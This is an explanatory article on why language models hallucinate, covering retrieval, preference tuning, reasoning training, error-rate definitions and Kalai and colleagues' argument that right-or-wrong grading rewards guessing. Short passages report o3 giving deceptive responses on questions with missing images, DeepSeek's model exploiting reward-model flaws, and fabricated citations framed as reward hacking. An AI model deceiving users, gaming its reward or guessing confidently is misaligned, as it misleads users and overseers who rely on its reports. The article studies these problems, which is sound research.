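# Do retrieval, human-feedback training and step-by-step reasoning reduce language-model hallucination while grading still rewards guessing?

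## What hallucination, abstention and the three methods are, and how errors are counted

A language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

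The better response was an abstention, which declines to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more detail. Three methods are said to reduce hallucination. Retrieval gives the model documents before it answers, preference tuning trains it towards responses that people like, and step-by-step reasoning has it work through a problem in writing first. Kalai and colleagues accept that such techniques help. But they argue that confident guessing will persist while most tests use right-or-wrong grading, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Checking that argument against the evidence requires distinguishing at least four quantities that publications call the "hallucination rate".

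### How developers make a model, and what each method changes

Developers build a model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text by having it predict the next word. The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights: fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. Pretraining text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models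 hallucinate* (2025) points out, so a base model that has not learned a person's birthday will still tend to produce a plausible date, a habit that post-training has to remove.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model relevant passages to use in its answer, and can do so without changing the model's weights. The system turns the user's question into a search query, and a search component called the retriever ranks documents or web pages against it and fetches the best few. The system then adds these passages to the prompt, and the model reads them and writes its answer. Each step can fail separately. The retriever may miss the right page, the page may be wrong or out of date, and the model may misread it or add something that isn't in it. If the fetched pages don't contain the answer, the model must still either guess or abstain.

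Preference tuning changes the weights. In the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, as Lambert describes it, developers first fine-tune the base model on example answers until it behaves like an assistant. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these choices they fit a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single number r. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

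P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A response that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise this number. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in words is

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

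The second term penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, and β sets how heavily. No term measures truth, so whether "I don't know" scores above or below a confident invention depends on what the judges preferred and what the reward model learned from them. The judges can also be models. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its reward models on 66,000 pairs for which its own earlier model had shown a clear preference across four separate judgments.

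Step-by-step reasoning comes in a cheap form and an expensive one. The cheap form is a prompt: the user adds "Let's think step by step", or a few worked examples, and the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The expensive form is reasoning training, which rewards the model for reaching a correct final answer through a long written chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure for a model called R1-Zero. For each question the model writes 16 responses. A program checks each final answer against the known one and also checks the format, and no one grades the steps in between. Each response then gets a value relative to its group:

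(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this family of methods in general as giving a correct answer a reward of 1 and anything else 0. Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each of the other twelve gets −0.58, even if it reads "I don't know". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one reproduction of DeepSeek's method penalized a missing answer more than a wrong one. It gave 2 points for a match, −1.5 for a mismatch, and −2 for an answer that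 was missing or that the checking program could not parse.

A single product can also combine these methods. DeepSeek's released R1 model went through reasoning training and then a stage that mixed correctness rewards with preference rewards. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model began to exploit flaws in the reward model. Comparing two finished models therefore seldom isolates the effect of one method.

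### Errors against the world and errors against a document

Kalai and colleagues use an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or outside reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is DeepSeek-V3's answer when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the word in the prompt has only one.

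This division matters a great deal for retrieval, which puts documents in the prompt. A model can faithfully repeat a superseded rule from an old page, so that its answer matches the document but is false. It can also add a true sentence that the page doesn't support, which is a real fault in legal work because the reader wants the authority as well as the rule. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) uses "hallucinations" to mean claims the documents don't support. A retrieval system can make few errors of one kind and many of the other, so results from a study like this are not directly comparable with scores on factual questions.

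The unit of counting differs too. The legal study reports one rate per claim and another per answer. One of its better systems, GPT-5 with a retriever called E5, produced an answer with nine unsupported claims, which adds nine to the claim count and one to the answer count. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model family, also reports both rates, but for factual errors. On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, gpt-5-thinking had a 65% smaller share of claims with an error than its predecessor o3, and a 78% smaller share of responses with at least one major error.

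### Three rates for short questions

Errors are easiest to count when each question has one short answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a benchmark built at OpenAI with 4,326 such questions, for instance who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got it wrong, so error rates on SimpleQA are far higher than in ordinary use. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging does not count as abstaining. For example, a response that names the right footballer and adds that another may have scored too, "but I am not totally sure", is graded incorrect.

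Write C for the number of correct answers, W for wrong ones and A for abstentions. Three rates follow.

- Wrong share = W / (C + W + A): of all questions, how many the model answered wrongly.
- Wrong among answered = W / (C + W): of the questions it tried, how many it got wrong.
- Guess rate = W / (W + A): of the questions it did not get right, how many it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

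The word "guess" in that last name is imprecise, because the rate includes confident errors and leaves out guesses that turned out to be correct.

OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its small reasoning models from 2025, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini (here called GPT-5-mini), both tested without web access. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the last two are derived from them.

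| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (the wrong share) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong among answered | 54% | 76% |
| Guess rate | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, but it makes nearly three times as many errors because it hardly ever abstains. Both models had reasoning training and neither could search, so having or lacking those methods does not explain the gap.

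Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested both models again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, against 20.6% and 76.8% for o4-mini. They then added a stated scoring rule to each question, meaning a rule for scoring errors and abstentions that the model can read (they call this an "open rubric"). This one told the model that only correct answers earn credit, so it should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its correct answers rose to 21.8%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. o4-mini's results barely changed, and GPT-5-mini was now slightly more accurate. For every hundred questions, GPT-5-mini abstained on about 62 fewer, and gave about 6 more correct answers and 56 more wrong ones, so it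 had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong. The two models can produce about the same number of these facts, but they differ greatly in how often they abstain when they can't produce the answer.

*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about people, places and other entities, shows the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions for 38.80% of entities, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often. Abstaining also makes a model less useful. GPT-5-mini declined about half of the benchmark's questions, and a model that declined all of them would have a wrong share of zero without answering anything.

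### Why the rate needs a name

All three rates rank GPT-5-mini and o4-mini in the same order, but the rates often conflict. In an invented example, a model without retrieval is asked 100 questions. It gets 30 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 40. With retrieval, it gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 5. Wrong among answered falls from 50% to 37%, but the wrong share rises from 30% to 35% and the guess rate rises from 43% to 88%. Someone could accurately cite these results for or against using retrieval.

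The two ways of counting errors rank some released models differently. In the GPT-5 system card's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models, gets 31% of questions wrong, while the full-sized gpt-5-thinking gets 40% wrong. The smaller model therefore hallucinates less as a share of all questions. But it gets only 11% right, compared with 55% for the larger model, so 74% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 42% for the larger model.

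OpenAI's "hallucination rate" on SimpleQA is the share of all questions answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same name for the guess rate, here calculated as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct. o4-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is 75% by OpenAI's definition and would be 99% by the benchmark's. The benchmark's definition can mislead readers about how reliable a model's answers are. GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had 16% and 26%. Haiku's rate was lower because it abstained far more often. Working back from the published figures, and setting partly correct answers aside, GPT-5 was wrong on about 56% of the questions it answered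 and Haiku on about 58%, so a user has no better reason to believe an answer from Haiku.

Wei and colleagues report "correct given attempted", which is one minus the rate of wrong answers among answered questions, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later revision of the benchmark, keeps that measure. Readers can check a claim that a method reduces hallucination only if it specifies which error rate fell, and the claim is much more useful if it includes the number of abstentions.

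A score can also account for the trade-off by including an error penalty. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining when p is above the confidence threshold, t = L / (1 + L). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero and a guess never lowers the score. On OpenAI's figures, o4-mini ranks ahead of GPT-5-mini under right-or-wrong grading, but any penalty above about 0.04 points reverses that order.

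A model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right to act on a confidence threshold. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, answers with higher stated confidence were more accurate, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues note in *Nature* that a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence in each answer, is perfectly calibrated.

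### What it means for grading to stay unchanged

Grading affects a model through its training reward and its selection score, and a reform can change one without changing the other. The training reward is the number that reinforcement learning raises by changing the model's weights. The selection score is the benchmark result that developers and leaderboards use to choose between finished models. The −0.58 for an abstention in the example above comes from a training reward. A selection score based only on accuracy would put o4-mini two points ahead of GPT-5-mini.

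Lambert describes leading laboratories as improving their models against a few chosen evaluations, and Kalai and colleagues say that scores also influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms. A developer could therefore train a model with an error penalty, find that it abstains sensibly, and then drop it because its accuracy had fallen. It is hard to know from outside how often this happens. Lambert adds that laboratories have many internal evaluations that the public never sees, so public leaderboards are only a proxy for the scores laboratories actually use to select models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower accuracy on SimpleQA than the model it replaced, so accuracy on that benchmark was not decisive in that case.

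Developers can change the training reward even if public leaderboards keep their scoring. In training gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI gave the model impossible tasks, with broken tools or missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. When testers later removed the images from a set of questions about charts, OpenAI classed 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, against 87% for o3. The two models differ in other ways too, so the reward may not account for the whole difference. Conversely, a leaderboard that adds an error penalty can change which model wins, but no model's weights change until developers change their training in response.

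"While grading still rewards guessing" thus means something different for each method. Retrieval and prompted reasoning can be used on a finished model without further training, so only the selection score matters, which affects whether a developer adopts the method. Preference tuning rewards whatever the judges liked, not correctness itself, and right-or-wrong grading can enter afterwards, when someone picks the model to release. In reasoning training as DeepSeek practised it on R1-Zero, the training reward is itself right-or-wrong grading, applied thousands of times before any benchmark is used.

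## The theoretical argument that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it has not learned, and right-or-wrong grading then gives developers a reason to leave some of that behavior uncorrected. Theorems with stated assumptions support the claim about pretraining. The claim about grading rests on a proof a few lines long, and most of the dispute is about how much follows from it.

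### What pretraining leaves behind

A 2025 preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech proves a lower limit on the errors of language models that do well at pretraining, the task of giving every possible text roughly the probability with which it occurs. The limit applies even if the training text contains no errors. A model can avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything or by repeating random documents from an error-free training set, but it would then do badly at pretraining.

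The proof compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. Then

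error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Half of the test consists of errors drawn uniformly at random, so each error that the model mistakes for a valid statement adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. But the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The model can also misclassify a valid statement by giving it a probability below the threshold. The model puts the same total probability below the threshold as the training text does, to within δ. Valid statements there can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

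The limit can be very close to a model's real error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. There are 365 possible dates, one true and 364 false. A model that has never seen the date gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date an error. This is correct for all the false dates but not for the true one, so its misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's real error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

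Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, training could easily lower the loss by scaling all of their probabilities up or down together. A model that always replies "I don't know" escapes the limit because ordinary text seldom contains that reply, which puts the model's δ close to 1. A model that doesn't hallucinate must therefore differ from the text it learned from.

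This kind of calibration differs from the match between confidence and accuracy that a model needs to decide when to abstain. A model could perfectly estimate its chance of being right, abstain on every birthday it had not learned, and still have a large δ. The two kinds are easy to confuse because the preprint also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where its confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

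### Facts that appear only once

An earlier theorem estimates how often a base model should invent facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They assumed ideal training data, in which documents are independent and each states at most one fact, always a true one. They also assumed that the model writes without a prompt.

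The estimate depends on how many facts the model has missed. The Good-Turing estimator, a method that goes back to Alan Turing, works this out from the training data. The share of documents whose fact appears exactly once is close to the chance that the next document will contain a new fact. This is because, if each document is left out in turn, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when that fact appears only once in the training data.

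A calibrated model gives about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

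where n is the number of training documents. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about. This version also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. As *Innovation* (2026) notes, without that assumption an error term grows with the number of documents, and for a large enough corpus the bound no longer rules anything out.

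Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and abstentions. Let s be the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once, N the number of examples, and |E| the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in a training set of 100 million examples. The corrections for the number of dates and the size of the sample subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 18% wrong. With a million examples, the minimum falls to about 8%. Country capitals appear many times, so the share that appears only once is close to zero and the bound gives no useful minimum. This is consistent with models rarely getting capitals wrong.

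The key step in the proof is to treat a person's birthday as if it were picked at random after training ended. Nothing in the training data depended on an unseen birthday, so this changes none of the probabilities, and no learning algorithm can do better than chance. The same paper describes a simple calibrated algorithm that comes close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains at the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. This shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The model learns how often people abstain on a question, which may not match what the model itself has failed to learn.

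Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the share of one-off facts, so a false-record rate below that share is consistent with it. The exact coefficients varied a great deal with the model and the data, so the result supports the direction of the effect much better than any particular rate.

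They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. They also repeated some training examples to make the models deliberately miscalibrated. When 28% of the facts appeared only once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smaller T5 model's hallucinations by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts held steady, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. Late repetition made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more, while early repetition cut their rate by 8–10%. The theorem allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, but it doesn't guarantee that any given kind of miscalibration will help. The models are small and old, the facts are very regular, and the published paper lists Kalai and Vempala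 as its reviewers, so an independent test on a modern base model would be very useful.

### Which method suits which error

The theorems link hallucination to the usual causes of misclassification, and the preprint's examples suggest which method should help with each. Retrieval should help with one-off facts, because the model lacks the information and a document can supply it. Kalai and Vempala concluded that their bound justifies consulting a database of facts while the model writes, even one built only from the training data.

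Such a database could also help with facts that a model has seen many times but stored badly. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, although the theorem gives no reason for models to invent the titles of books and articles. These titles appear on CVs, in catalogues and in other people's references, so few should occur only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

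Letter-counting errors have another cause, because the prompt already contains all the information needed. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and in the preprint's example, DEEPSEEK might be split into D/EEP/SEE/K. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds, but DeepSeek-R1, which had reasoning training, wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. The preprint attributes such errors to a model poorly suited to the task, a problem that more examples or a web search may not fix. Its simplest case is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

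Language models learn common misconceptions from training text in which many people repeat a false claim. Reasoning that starts from the claim may not expose it, and retrieval may fetch another page that repeats it. People who compare responses can mark the claim down if they know it is false, and the preprint cites studies in which preference tuning and related training reduced misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Preference tuning is much less useful for supplying a birthday the model doesn't know, because judgments about other responses contain no information about the date, but it could still teach the model to abstain.

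Some questions cannot be answered with any of the three methods. The preprint's example is a request to decrypt a message without the key, where the computation is too hard for any practical system and "I don't know" is a valid response. Another example is a question about an unlisted birthday. A model can avoid an error on these questions only by abstaining, which right-or-wrong grading does not reward.

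### Why a guess beats an abstention

The preprint's central claim about grading, Observation 1, is that abstaining never has the highest expected score on a question graded right or wrong. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to which answer the grader will accept.

The proof compares guessing with abstaining, which always scores 0. There are finitely many plausible answers, and the grader gives at least one of them a 1. Their chances of being correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a positive chance of scoring 1. That answer's expected score is above 0, which is higher than the score for abstaining.

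The proof holds however the model arrived at its beliefs, so it applies equally to a model that has searched the web, reasoned for an hour or had preference tuning. It also applies widely, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The proof shows that guessing raises the expected score, but not by how much. With k possible answers, the best guess has at least a 1/k chance of being correct. Blind guesses should yield fewer than two correct answers on 600 birthday questions, compared with 150 on 600 four-option questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar distinction. On multiple-choice tests, random guessing beats abstaining even when the model has no information about the answer, whereas on open questions the advantage depends on the model having some signal. The reward for guessing is therefore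 largest on multiple-choice questions and on questions where the model has partial information, and close to zero where it has none and there are many possible answers.

The proof also doesn't address how a model should phrase its guess. If a grader checks only the date, "possibly 10 September, but I'm unsure" earns the same point as stating the date with no hedge. So Observation 1 explains why a model would answer when it should abstain, but it doesn't by itself explain why the answer sounds certain. That may come more from the style of the training text or from what human judges prefer.

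With an error penalty of L, guessing raises the expected score only if p, the chance of being right, satisfies p − L(1 − p) > 0. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, t = L/(1 + L), so the penalty that produces a chosen threshold is L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The preprint misprints this as 2, which would put the threshold at 67%, but the *Nature* paper has the correct figure. A grader can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts these marks to the penalty scale, so both scales rank models identically.

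If a benchmark penalizes wrong answers without stating the penalty, a model has no basis for setting the confidence threshold above which it should answer. A threshold that suits one penalty will lead it to answer too often or too rarely under another. If the question states the penalty, a single model can do well at every penalty level by answering only when its confidence exceeds the corresponding threshold. The preprint calls this behavioral calibration. Mathematics competitions and several national entrance exams already do much the same by telling students how many marks they will lose for a wrong answer.

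### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It is 90% sure of its answer on 400 of them and 20% sure on the other 600, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers everything, it should get 360 + 120 = 480 right and 520 wrong. Now suppose retrieval finds useful documents for 400 of the uncertain questions, so the model is 90% sure on 800 and 20% sure on 200. The table shows the results if it answers everything and if it abstains when it is only 20% sure.

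| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, always answers | 480 | 520 | 0 | 480 | −40 | −1,080 |
| No retrieval, abstains if unsure | 360 | 40 | 600 | 360 | 320 | 240 |
| Retrieval, always answers | 760 | 240 | 0 | 760 | 520 | 40 |
| Retrieval, abstains if unsure | 720 | 80 | 200 | 720 | 640 | 480 |

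Retrieval cuts wrong answers from 520 to 240 without changing the grading. It also raises accuracy, so a developer who cares only about right-or-wrong scores has good reason to adopt it. The same is true of step-by-step reasoning and any other method that turns wrong answers into right ones.

Right-or-wrong grading discourages abstention. With retrieval in place, abstaining on the remaining 200 questions would avoid 160 wrong answers and give up 40 right ones, but the developer would see only a fall in the score from 760 to 720. Any penalty above 0.25 points per wrong answer would make abstaining score higher than guessing, because at 0.25 points the 160 errors exactly cancel the 40 correct answers. Retrieval has left 200 questions on which guessing raises the expected score, down from 600, but the incentive to guess on each of them is unchanged.

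The abstaining model without retrieval makes the fewest errors, 40, and declines 600 questions. With retrieval, it makes 80 errors but gives twice as many correct answers. In both cases, 10% of its answers are wrong.

The example optimistically assumes that the model can identify which questions it is unsure about, and that retrieval raises accuracy and confidence by the same amount. If a misleading document raised the model's confidence in a false answer to 90%, the model would still answer under a 75% confidence threshold.

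### From benchmark scores to trained behaviour

Observation 1 describes the best strategy for taking a test, which training does not necessarily produce. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the argument that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* identifies one direct route, the use of a benchmark as training data. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning on GSM8K, an honest "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

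Otherwise grading affects models through the selection score, and how much it does depends on what else developers care about. They can accept a lower score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. In the example above, abstaining after retrieval lowers accuracy by four percentage points, which a company might well accept if its customers were complaining about invented facts.

Developers can also choose a training reward that differs from the benchmark. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full reward for either a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty. The argument therefore explains why guessing might persist, and why it is likely to wherever accuracy decides which models are kept, but it doesn't prove that guessing must persist.

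A wrong answer can result from a lack of knowledge, a reward for guessing, or both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. Counting o4-mini's errors on obscure questions doesn't show how many would disappear if guessing weren't rewarded. Separating the causes requires an experiment that holds the model's knowledge fixed and changes the incentive to guess.

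*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further and rejects the incentive explanation, arguing that a language model has no mechanism for detecting that a statement lacks grounding. Rewarding abstention on a benchmark therefore can't make the model abstain at the right times. Abstaining would become another pattern of words that the model reproduces when the context seems to fit.

This objection is right that incentives alone don't give a model knowledge of its own limits, and Observation 1 takes the model's beliefs as given. But the claim that models have no usable signal is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* results for GPT-5-mini. About 43% of the answers it chose to give were right, compared with about 9% of the extra answers it gave when told to guess, assuming that its original answers stayed much the same. A model with no usable signal would have been right about equally often in both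 groups. Kalai and Vempala also cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's own probabilities, its internal activations or its answers to follow-up questions.

OpenAI adds that recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. If OpenAI is right, better models won't automatically be better at abstaining, because they have more partial knowledge to assess.

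### Search, reasoning and the hope of perfect accuracy

According to the preprint's passage headed "Search (and reasoning) are not panaceas", studies have shown that retrieval reduces hallucinations. But Observation 1 also applies to models with retrieval, and right-or-wrong grading "still rewards guessing whenever search fails to yield a confident answer". The passage also gives errors in letter counting as an example of miscalculations that search may not help with.

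The heading mentions reasoning, but the text under it discusses only search, and elsewhere the preprint uses letter counting to show that reasoning helps. The case against relying on reasoning therefore has to come from Observation 1. A model that is still unsure after careful reasoning gains from guessing, just as it does after an unsuccessful search. Longer reasoning also can't supply a birthday that the model never saw and can't infer from what it did see.

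Higher accuracy leaves less room for error, whatever the grading rewards. In the 1,000-question example, a model that is right on 990 questions can be wrong on at most 10. This partly supports the view that the problem will solve itself if search and better models bring accuracy close to 100%, because there will be hardly any questions left to guess on. According to OpenAI's summary, some models already get nearly everything right on simple tests such as SimpleQA, and so eliminate hallucinations there.

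Kalai and colleagues reply that some real questions will remain unanswerable, such as those that ask for an unlisted birthday or something impossible. In its summary, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason. Some questions are also ambiguous until the user clarifies them.

The reply is sound as a claim about what users ask, but it applies less directly to benchmark scores. Benchmark writers usually keep questions whose answers they can verify, so an unlisted birthday is unlikely to be on the test, and guessing it earns no points. Observation 1 doesn't cover questions with no correct answer either. Its proof requires at least one answer that scores 1, and if every answer scores 0, a guess only ties with an abstention. For unanswerable questions, the worry must be that models learn to guess on answerable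 questions and then also guess on unanswerable ones. That is plausible, but it depends on how training generalises and needs separate evidence.

Today's models are also far from 100% accuracy on hard questions. As long as they have only partial knowledge of many answers, right-or-wrong grading rewards them for guessing on answerable questions, so the argument doesn't depend on unanswerable ones.

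### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that no language model can avoid hallucinating. If that were true of hallucination in the ordinary sense, changing the grading could reduce it but never eliminate it.

The best-known proof is by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a formal world by a function that gives each question exactly one correct output, and they count a model as hallucinating if it fails to match that function on even one question. The proof uses diagonalization, a technique from set theory. They number all the models and all the questions, then choose a correct answer to question 1 that differs from model 1's output, a correct answer to question 2 that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they choose a correct answer to each question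 that differs from the outputs of all the models up to that number. Each model is then wrong on the question with its own number and on every later question.

The theorem shows that for any model there is some possible world in which it errs. The facts of that world are chosen to contradict the model, so the theorem doesn't show that the model errs on the questions people actually ask about the real world. Xu and colleagues also give more concrete cases. For example, listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must fail when n is large enough.

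Their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the function specifies some other output. In their discussion, they accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, and they limit the practical conclusion to models that eventually answer something outside their training data. They argue that prompting a model to reason step by step can't eliminate hallucination, because the model is still a computable function covered by the theorem. But their general theorem doesn't apply to a model that consults an outside database, because the database gives it information about the correct answers beyond its training examples. They call this approach potentially effective but leave open how well it scales.

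Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate these results and add one based on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm answers this correctly for every program, so any computable model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. But their theorem allows the model only two outputs, 1 for "stops" and 0 for "runs forever". The conclusion no longer follows if the model can also answer "I don't know". For example, a system could run each program for a million steps, answer "stops" if it stopped, and abstain otherwise, which would leave many questions unanswered but never produce a wrong answer.

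The preprint's counterexample works the same way. It is a system that looks up known answers in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because pretraining pushes them to match their training text. Vempala said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

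The two sides mostly prove different things. Xu and colleagues show that no model can answer every question correctly in every possible world. Kalai and colleagues show that a system can avoid false answers in the actual world by abstaining on some questions. Only the second result concerns hallucination in the sense of a confident falsehood. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes a middle position. A model can err on infinitely many possible questions and still have a very low error rate, because those questions may be a tiny share of what users ask.

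The preprint's counterexample, a database with a calculator, lacks breadth. It can't summarise a new report or suggest why a program crashes. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, showing that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A useful assistant would have to answer more questions than the database but still decline some, and grading affects where developers strike that balance. Under right-or-wrong grading, the database would never score lower, and could score higher, if it replaced every "I don't know" with a guess.

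## Experiments with and without retrieval

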